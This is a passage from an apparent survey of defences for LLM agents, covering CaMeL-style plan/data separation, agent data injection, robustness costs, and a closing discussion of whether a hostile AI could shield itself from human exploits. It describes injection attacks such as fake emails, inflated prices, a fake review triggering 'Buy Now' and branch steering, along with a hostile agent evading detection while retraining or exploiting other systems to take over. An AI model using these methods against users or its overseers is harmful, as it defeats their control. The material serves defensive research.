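The defences described so far try to stop hostile input from fooling the system. A defender can instead assume that some component will be fooled, and limit the harm by restricting what each component can access or do.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for AI agents. Once an agent has read untrusted input, meaning anything an attacker could have written, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The rule doesn't require making the model harder to fool.

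### Least privilege

Least privilege is an old computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access its task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) adds that any extra access for a particular action should end when the action does. But an agent can typically use all its tools at any time, whether or not the task needs them, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out.

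If a user asks an agent to summarise today's emails, an agent under least privilege could read those emails but not send or delete any, so a hidden instruction to forward them would fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists finer restrictions on the recipient or amount in each action, on how much of a tool's output the model sees, and on how much authority an agent can pass to a helper.

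Setting these limits is hard when the agent is useful because it is flexible. In a system called Progent, a language model drafts the rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), any change that would widen the agent's access needs approval.

### Separating the plan from the data

Least privilege can't help much when the task requires a dangerous tool. An assistant that has to email a document could also email it to the wrong person. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to an isolated model that has no tools. The privileged model can pass along the isolated model's answers without reading them.

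CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through their main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

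1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. The isolated model reads the notes and returns the name and the address.
4. The interpreter tags both values with where they came from and who may read them. Anything computed from these values inherits their tags.
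5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the check fails, it blocks the email or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An instruction to forward all the user's email does nothing, because the program has no such step and the isolated model can't add one. The attacker might instead get the isolated model to return a false address for Bob. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that Willison's original design would have sent the document there. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and no wording in the notes can change that record, so the policy check can stop the email.

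### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instructions and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The guarantee holds against adaptive attackers because the model that writes the plan never reads their text. It requires the interpreter to work correctly and the user's request to be trustworthy, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request loses the protection.

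The policies also guarantee that no tool receives a value they forbid, but this guarantee is only as good as the policies themselves. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, criticise a CaMeL policy that allows payments only if the recipient's details come from the user. This is too strict for someone who asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the details come from the email. It is also too lenient, because it doesn't restrict the amount. If someone asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker's web page could inflate it.

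Neither guarantee ensures that the data is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who can write to the calendar can't send the email elsewhere, but can change what it says. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. An agent that follows a correct plan to pay the invoice pays the attacker, perhaps days later if it stored the details. Tags record where the account number came from, but an honest invoice and a forged one from the same inbox may have the same tags. A policy that relies on tags would then block both invoices or neither.

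### Security and lost usefulness

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 harmless tasks in email, banking, messaging and travel with a set of prompt injections. The CaMeL paper claims that its design "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests confirmed that CaMeL was secure, but it completed far fewer tasks than other agents.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, which is more flexible, completed 59. SecureClaw's designers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found a large loss, with CaMeL in its strictest mode completing 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for an agent without it. CaMeL also takes more computation.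 In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it read 2.82 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on the median task and wrote 2.73 times as many.

Some of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format. Even with these descriptions and no policies in force, CaMeL lowered success on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners may reduce it further.

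Policies can reduce task completion by as much again. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also writes a complete plan first. When they switched on its information-flow checks, no attacks succeeded, but the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 53% to 29%. Most of the lost tasks involved using outside information in a sensitive action, which is often what the user wants.

The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent put a summary of database records into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database made the messaging agent email private data to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models,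 the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence, so the argument from the design is stronger evidence of security than the 0% rate. On the professional tasks, the extension lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Agent data injection

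A July 2026 study by Choi and colleagues covers attacks that contain no instructions. Agents often read records that mix trusted and untrusted data. An email service verifies the sender's address, for example, but the sender can write anything in the body. In agent data injection, an attacker writes untrusted text that imitates the record's format, so that the model mistakes part of it for trusted data. Text in the body of one email might then look to the agent like a second email from a colleague. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because language models interpret formats less strictly than ordinary software does.

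They showed that such attacks could work on real products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, a user asked a web agent to summarise product reviews, and a fake entry inside a review led it to press "Buy Now". Asking the user for confirmation didn't reliably help, because some requests didn't identify the button the agent was about to press and others included an explanation based on the false data.

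They then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tried them on agents built on GPT-5.2. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without added defences. Data injection did much better:

| Defence | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, which screens inputs | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, which screens actions | 45.4% |
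| IsolateGPT, which plans first | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

The input detector caught 35% of the ordinary injections but none of the 108 new attacks, which look like legitimate data. AlignmentCheck checks for actions that don't fit the user's request, but in these attacks the agent still does what the user asked, using false data. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the attacks through and referred the other 14 to a human, giving the right reason for only one of those.

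CaMeL without policies failed because the isolated model misread the records and returned false values, which the plan then used. With normal policies it should have done better, but a bug removed the tags from values that the isolated model extracted. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks, as described above.

Random codes were a partial defence that interfered much less with ordinary work. Agents using them still completed 83.3% of harmless tasks. The system adds six random characters to the name of each trusted field, and an attacker who doesn't know them can't produce a convincing copy. If each character can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, or 31 bits. The code therefore works as a secret, unlike the noise in most randomized defences.

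In separate tests on six models, the codes cut the attack success rate on structured records from 31–43% to at most 3%. On web pages, where random codes replaced the predictable numbers that identify buttons, the rate fell from 33–100% to zero. Attackers who had the right code still succeeded on web pages at least 60% of the time, so the defense there depended on keeping the codes secret. On structured records, having the right code rarely helped the attacker. The prompt also told models to trust only fields with the code, which may have made them more careful in general. The web agent ChatGPT Atlas already used random identifiers, and the attack on it failed.

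Most of the attacks that still worked on full agents added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history. When asked for the total, an agent included the false payment even though the payment lacked the right code. Ordinary software could reject such an item before it reaches the model, but only if the software has the original record, where the false item appears as part of text that someone wrote.

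### Agents that must learn as they go

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to tell which tasks suit a fixed plan. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data is. Sending Bob his document is close to this, because the steps stay the same when the name and address change. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the agent can't choose its actions until it has read the list.

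An open-ended agent has many tasks of the second kind. It can look up a fact, such as a price, and keep it in a tagged variable without changing the plan. But a manual it reads to learn how to do something has to influence the plan, as does a message or discovery that gives it its next goal. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly fails its tests. Each error message determines what to try next, and each repair changes the next error message, so nobody could write out all the branches in advance.

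They also note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy. The benchmark therefore makes fixed plans look more useful than they would be to an agent with varied work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that designers have mostly applied these plans to agents that have a few tools with known effects. On the web, isolation can prevent even simple comparisons. The planner in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) considers one page element at a time and can't compare values between elements, so it couldn't pick the cheaper of two products.

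*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend fixed plans to agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. The agent writes its plan before seeing the screen, with branches for what it might find. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens. A small open model did slightly better with the defence than without it, but only when it had three attempts.

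An attacker can target any branch in the plan. Foerster and colleagues placed false cookie notices inside advertisements, which made the agent follow a branch that the planner had written for real cookie notices and led it to another website. They call this branch steering. Checking the page's code or asking a second model did not reliably stop it.

### More flexible designs

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides untrusted data from the planner but lets the planner open it. Once the planner does, FIDES treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted and restricts what it can do. The planner can also query an isolated model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, that cannot contain a hidden instruction. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the reasoning model o1, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of policy enforcement.

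Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the usual comparisons are unfair to secure designs. An undefended agent completes more tasks, but in practice people often have to approve its important actions. They therefore counted the tasks an agent could finish without approval. With o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data, so a user who vouches for an email listing ten jobs answers one question instead of ten.

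But one mistaken answer then authorises all ten jobs. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will recognise and stop an attack when the system asks them, but Choi and colleagues' experience with confirmation messages casts doubt on this. Kolluri and colleagues themselves warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

Designers also disagree about whether a planner should get a second try. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan against the rules before any tool runs, then reports any violation to the planner, which can repair the plan. The system hasn't read any untrusted data at that stage, so an attacker can't use such data to influence the repair. Girrens and Wang reject even this, because a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. Checking in advance doesn't help when a plan follows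 the rules but meets an unforeseen obstacle, such as a web service that has closed.

*Kaer* (2026) allows changes to a plan after a failure, but only through seven kinds of repair, such as running a step again or giving it to another agent. Xiang and colleagues would let a language model judge each proposed change. The judge would see only a structured description of the change, never the web page or email that prompted it, which would make it harder for an attacker to manipulate. They concede that this gives up the full formal guarantee, and compare their aim to a human assistant who sometimes falls for a good phishing email but ignores orders from a stranger's social media post.

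## What outside protection costs compared with robust weights

Separating an agent's plan from its data can stop every attack in a benchmark and still leave most of the user's tasks undone. A defence can therefore have serious drawbacks even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A fair comparison with robust weights includes everything the defender has to spend or give up under each approach.

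### The price of robust weights

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1, and one of its features matches the class 95% of the time. Thousands of other features are random numbers whose mean is shifted very slightly from zero towards the class. Each of these is almost useless alone, but together they are very reliable. If there are 10,000 of them, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by 0.03, their average has the same sign as the class more than 99% of the time.

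An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features indicate the wrong class as strongly as they had indicated the right one, so a classifier that relies on them is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs can have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this problem. The limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 76% for one with 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the problem itself.

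Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are not like this. They compared images from different classes in CIFAR-10 and found that even the closest pair differed by 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in standard tests may change each value by at most 0.031, so they can't turn an image of one class into an image of another. They also proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any data with such gaps. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class.

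Nobody can build that classifier, because it needs to know every possible image of every class. But the proof shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable on these datasets, provided the images outside them are as well separated as those inside. The difficulty is in learning, since adversarially trained networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for one training method and raised its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% with no loss of clean accuracy.

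Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into the share of images a classifier gets wrong without an attack and the share it gets right until an attacker alters them. Their training method, TRADES, lets developers choose how much weight to give each part, but developers have yet to get both close to zero.

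Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models on each dataset:

| Dataset and permitted change to each colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3% of its range | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 3% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

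The gaps in the last column are larger than the accuracy lost to robustness alone, since the best ordinary models often have better designs too. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, the robust model's clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with eleven others, and on a small network two of the established ones reach only about 81% clean and 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

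Robust weights lose much less clean accuracy when they only have to resist weaker attackers. When the total change to a CIFAR-10 image could be at most 0.5, using the same measure as smoothing certificates, the best model had 87.3% robust accuracy and 95.5% clean accuracy, about the same clean accuracy as an ordinary network of similar design.

Robust weights also take more computation to train. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the usual method runs a ten-step attack on each image. Their best model trained on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation developers used. Human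 accuracy on attacked images seems to have a similar limit, because some attacks change a tiny picture so much that it no longer shows the original object. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take roughly a billion times the computation of their best model.

### Four kinds of cost

Outside protection avoids most of the training cost, but the defender pays in other ways.

A vote among three models takes about three times the computation of one. A developer pays for adversarial training once but pays for outside protection on every query, so which costs less depends on how much people use the model. Suppose ordinary training costs $1 million, adversarial training costs nine times as much, and each query costs one cent to answer. Outside protection that adds 1% to the cost of each query would match the extra $8 million in training costs after 80 billion queries. Protection that doubles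 the cost of each query would match it after 800 million. Someone who runs a downloaded model a few thousand times a day would take centuries to reach either figure.

Checks add less delay when they run in parallel than when they run one after another, though they use the same amount of computation. Three half-second checks delay an answer by half a second in parallel and by a second and a half in sequence. The delay from checking the model's output is harder to hide, because the system must either hold text back until the check finishes or risk showing part of a harmful answer.

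**Harmless inputs refused.** Each refusal has a small cost for the defender and sometimes a large one for the person refused.

An agent under strict limits may accept a request but be unable to finish it because its designer has ruled out a necessary step.

The table sets these costs beside what each defence achieved:

| Protection | Computation or delay per use | Ordinary performance | Result under attack |
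|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best CIFAR-10 model | none added | 93.6% clean accuracy | 75% robust accuracy |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | dozens of runs of a large network | 89% clean accuracy | 48% robust accuracy, or 17% if any of ten cleanings may fail |
| Smoothing with ready-made parts on ImageNet | 10,000 noisy copies per certificate | clean accuracy falls from 88.6% to 82.8% | 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
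| Blacklight's query history | one fingerprint and search | 0.2% of harmless queries rejected | best adaptive attack succeeds at least 99% of the time |
| Seven stacked safeguards on Vicuna-7B | several extra model runs | refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts rise from 8% to 83% | the guard model alone cuts one attack's success from 74% to 3% |
| Anthropic's production classifiers | probably under 1% more computation | 0.05% of real queries refused | one high-risk breach in 198,000 attempts |
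| Longer reasoning in o1-preview | more text to generate and a longer wait | usually improves | human attackers need 23 attempts per success instead of 11 |
| CaMeL | 2.8 times as much text to read | strict mode completes 36.5% of tasks instead of 86.5% | strict mode stops all 108 data injections |
| Random codes in field names | a few extra characters | 83.3% of tasks completed instead of 86.5% | data injection succeeds 29% of the time instead of 49% |

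The attacks differ too much for the last column to rank the defences. For small changes to images, however, the comparison is fairly direct, and outside protection does worse than robust weights. DiffPure has lower clean accuracy and much lower robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained network, and it takes far more compute to run. Smoothing provides a guarantee, which adversarial training doesn't, but with much lower accuracy. For a total change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 65.5%, compared with the 87.3% that Bunzel lists for a network tested only by attack.

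For language models, robust weights may not be available. The three trained defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed at least 96% of the time, so their lower running costs matter little. Anthropic's classifiers give the most protection for their cost of any defence in the table, but they guard a narrow subject that few honest users need to ask about.

### False alarms among rare attacks

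When attacks are rare, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones. It raises 95 correct alarms, but it also rejects 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 168 hours to find the 95 attacks.

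In general, if a share π of inputs is hostile, and the detector catches a share h of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Attacks are usually rare, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's production system refuses real queries, would remove about 9,500 false ones. Even then, only 16% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless inputs.

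A second check on flagged inputs helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag 90 of the 95 attacks and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. It would examine only about 1% of all inputs, which makes it practical to use a large model there.

Stacking layers so that any one of them can refuse an input has the opposite effect. If seven layers each reject 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject

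1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%

That is 68,000 refusals per million harmless inputs. To keep the total at 1%, each layer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.14%. Layers that flag the same harmless inputs would cause fewer refusals in total, but they would probably also miss more of the same attacks.

False positives are an even bigger problem for agents, because a single task can include many checks. If a detector examines each of 50 steps and wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts 39% of harmless tasks. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it interrupts 2.5%.

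An adaptive attacker could push the 95% catch rate close to zero. The detector would then no longer stop the attacker, but it would still raise as many false alarms as before.

### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Some researchers accept the cost of training a robust model and then use an ordinary one to win back clean accuracy. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that the two models give to each answer:

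(1 − α) · ordinary model + α · robust model

The robust model has weight α, between 0 and 1, and the ordinary model has weight 1 − α. To see why this can work, suppose the ordinary model is always completely confident. Under attack it puts all its confidence in a wrong answer, which adds 1 − α to that answer's combined score. The combined model then picks the right answer only if the robust model's probability for it exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.5 that lead would have to be more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, and with α = 0.6 it has to be more than about 67.

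On unaltered images, the same threshold lets the ordinary model correct the robust model's mistakes unless the robust model's lead is above 67 points. Bai and colleagues found that one robust network had an average lead of 77 points when it was right under attack, but only 43 points when it was wrong on unaltered images. A threshold between those two averages mostly lets the better model decide in each case.

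Adaptive smoothing also adds a third network, adapted from an attack detector, which chooses α for each image. On CIFAR-100 the system had 85.2% clean accuracy, ten points more than the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, and 38.7% robust accuracy, six points less. Attackers can also target the third network, and the designers found that it mainly resisted the kinds of attack they had trained it on.

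*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network. It adjusts the robust model's scores with a three-number formula that makes confident answers more confident and doubtful ones less so. Choosing the numbers takes about an hour of attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and a few seconds of searching, with no further training. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 percentage points higher than that of the best unmixed robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. These are the designers' own tests, though they used attacks adapted to the mixture.

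Mixing the two models is worthwhile for anyone who already has a robust model and can run both, but it doesn't replace the robust model. In the 2023 experiments with a fixed α, accuracy under attack stayed near zero until the robust model had about half the weight. The ordinary model contributes nothing when an attacker has fooled it, so nearly all the mixture's robustness comes from adversarially trained weights. Defenders can download such weights for images, but nobody has published a language model that is similarly robust to arbitrary text.

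### How the costs change over time

Computation is the cost most likely to fall. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, voting over ten copies of an input next year would cost less than a single answer does now. But attackers benefit too, and if their searches became cheaper at the same rate, one that costs $13,000 today would cost $1,000 in a year. Cheaper computation also wouldn't reduce the harm from refusals and abandoned tasks.

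Larger models don't clearly favour attackers or defenders. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that without adversarial training, larger language models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to learn from but more computation overall. Attackers gained more than defenders from extra computation at every size tested, although the trend suggested that this might eventually reverse in much larger models.

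Defenders can also spend money on finding and repairing weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat this as a game in which the defender commits to a budget and the attacker responds to it. Both sides race to find a weakness. The defender finds it at rate m, and the attacker at rate r for each unit of effort. If the attacker wins the race, the weakness remains usable until the defender repairs it, at rate μ. Each unit of that time is worth v to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs c. Attacking doesn't pay at all if

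m × μ ≥ vr/c

Otherwise, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). If v = 4 and the other variables are 1, that probability is 50%. The defender could deter the attack by finding weaknesses four times as fast, repairing them four times as fast, or doing both twice as fast.

Deterrence may cost more than it is worth. If a successful attack costs the defender L per unit of time, and the repair rate is fixed, full deterrence is best only if raising m by one unit costs no more than Lc/(2vr). Above that price, the defender should accept some successful attacks, though faster repair still limits the damage. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the attacker gets in 58% of the time whether the defender pays for discovery alone or for discovery and repair, but paying for both cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 units to 0.25.

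In the model, cheaper computation for both sides can also leave the defender slightly worse off. With the repair rate held at 1 and each extra unit of discovery costing 1, deterrence requires m = 4, and raising m from 1 to 4 costs 3. If both sides' costs fall 13-fold, deterrence requires m = 52, and raising m from 1 to 52 costs 51/13, or about 3.9. The defender pays more because the discovery rate it started with now counts for less.

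These numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that each repair works, and it leaves out the harmless inputs that repairs may cause the system to refuse. In its most optimistic result, steady testing eventually finds and fixes every weakness in a fixed, finite set of attacks, as long as no repair undoes another. If the set keeps growing, as it does when AI models accept longer inputs, the defender can eventually block any particular attack and still always be vulnerable to others.

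Attackers can also try to increase the computation that the protection uses. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked systems that pass an image through several models, such as a traffic monitor that sends people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. The plate reader uses about 32 times as much computation per item. The altered images made the first model report many cars that weren't there, which gave the plate reader far more to process. Across five such systems, the attack multiplied computation by up to 2,407, compared with 117 for the strongest attack that ignored the later stages.

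On a traffic monitor built from fully trained models, ten altered images raised plate readings from 6 to 9,315 and cut the system's speed to about 1% of normal. A single altered image among a hundred halved the speed. Limiting the queue between models restored half to two thirds of the speed, but only by discarding about 96% of detections without regard to which were real.

Attackers can add less work to a language model's safeguards when each input triggers at most one resource-intensive check. Anthropic's two-stage cascade sends about 10% of exchanges to its larger classifier, so an attacker who got every exchange flagged could multiply that classifier's work by about ten at most. The risk is greater where one input can trigger many checks, a long chain of reasoning or repeated requests for human approval. A defender can limit the work sent to a resource-intensive check, but must then refuse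 the remaining inputs or let them through unchecked.

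## Whether a hostile agent could protect itself this way

Companies limit how much protection they put around a model because refused requests and slow answers drive customers away. A hostile AI agent would have no customers, so it might accept much heavier protection. Some people hope that humans could stop a hostile AI by exploiting its flaws, which would be harder if this protection worked.

### The argument and the objection

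Attackers who find adversarial inputs are often much weaker than the system they fool, at least at that system's task. If a hostile agent had similar flaws, people might be able to trick it even if they couldn't outplan it. In an online discussion of FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a reader suggested that people could get such an agent to admit it had already broken into a server. The reader also mentioned fighting robot armies with adversarial inputs, but thought this sounded implausible.

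A hostile agent could add defences around itself, such as several models that vote or a filter on what it reads, without retraining its weights. Retraining might take more computing power than it could get without people noticing.

The same reader expected exploits to matter most once AI systems could retrain themselves without human consent. Solving robustness would then help hostile systems too, though the reader still thought it would do more good than harm. One of the essay's authors replied that if robustness is achievable in practice, advanced AI systems will eventually achieve it themselves. There might be only a short period when an agent is dangerous enough for people to need exploits but can't yet remove its own flaws.

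That reply depends on a doubtful condition, and the objection assumes even more. It assumes that an agent can become robust enough by adding parts around a vulnerable model, but attackers have defeated most such defences that they seriously tried to break.

The two also discussed leaving some flaws in on purpose. A developer might make a model robust in general but plant a few secret triggers, using cryptography to make them very hard to find. This is conjecture, and an agent that rewrote or blurred its inputs might disable a trigger without finding it.

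Flaws can also help a hostile AI. Another reader pointed out that much of the economy will run on AI systems with similar weaknesses. A hostile AI otherwise too weak to take over might succeed by exploiting those systems.

### FAR.AI's forecast

In 2023 the essay gave subjective probabilities for when adversarial robustness would be solved. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

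| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| before transformative AI | 20% |
| after transformative AI | 45% |
| never | 35% |

These numbers imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable. If they are, the chance of a later solution is 45/80, or 56%.

The paper considers a late solution most likely because much of the world's economy would by then depend on vulnerable systems, which would attract money to the problem, and AI could do part of the research. It compares this to cryptography, where codebreakers and codemakers were evenly matched for decades before ciphers appeared that have resisted attack ever since. But advances in machine learning tend to help attackers as well as defenders, and intelligence hasn't made humans robust, since some people lose everything they own to cults. These arguments are all informed guesswork.

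In the forecast, "solved" means that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this standard even if attackers could always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade, or if it temporarily lost control of most of its resources. The standard is sensible for an AI that people want to keep running. But people fighting a hostile AI might only need it to lose control for long enough that they could switch it off. A hostile agent might therefore need to be more robust than this standard requires.

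A reader also pointed out that, under the definition, an exploitable AI that had already taken over the world would count as solved, because nobody would still be able to exploit it.

### KataGo and its search

The best evidence about very capable systems comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. FAR.AI's researchers chose it because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. An opponent can only make legal moves, and since the goal is to beat an opponent, a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust.

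KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search runs the network on many possible future positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. The search does not change the network's weights, so it is a system-level layer, comparable to longer reasoning in a language model.

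In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. Each opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule outside the network that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and KataGo played almost as well as before.

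They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often realises its mistake only one move before the capture. The adversary isn't good at Go and loses to human amateurs. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

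| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, it takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware, and it still lost most of its games. More search did help, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

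This adversary used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. That is a small amount for beating a superhuman program, but most attackers could not obtain 14% of the computation used to train a leading language model. It is unknown whether attacking such a model would take the same proportion.

People can also use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional win almost every game.

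### Three attempts to fix KataGo

A hostile agent might also be able to retrain itself, and work on KataGo gives some idea of how far that would help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, all of which changed the network:

- KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
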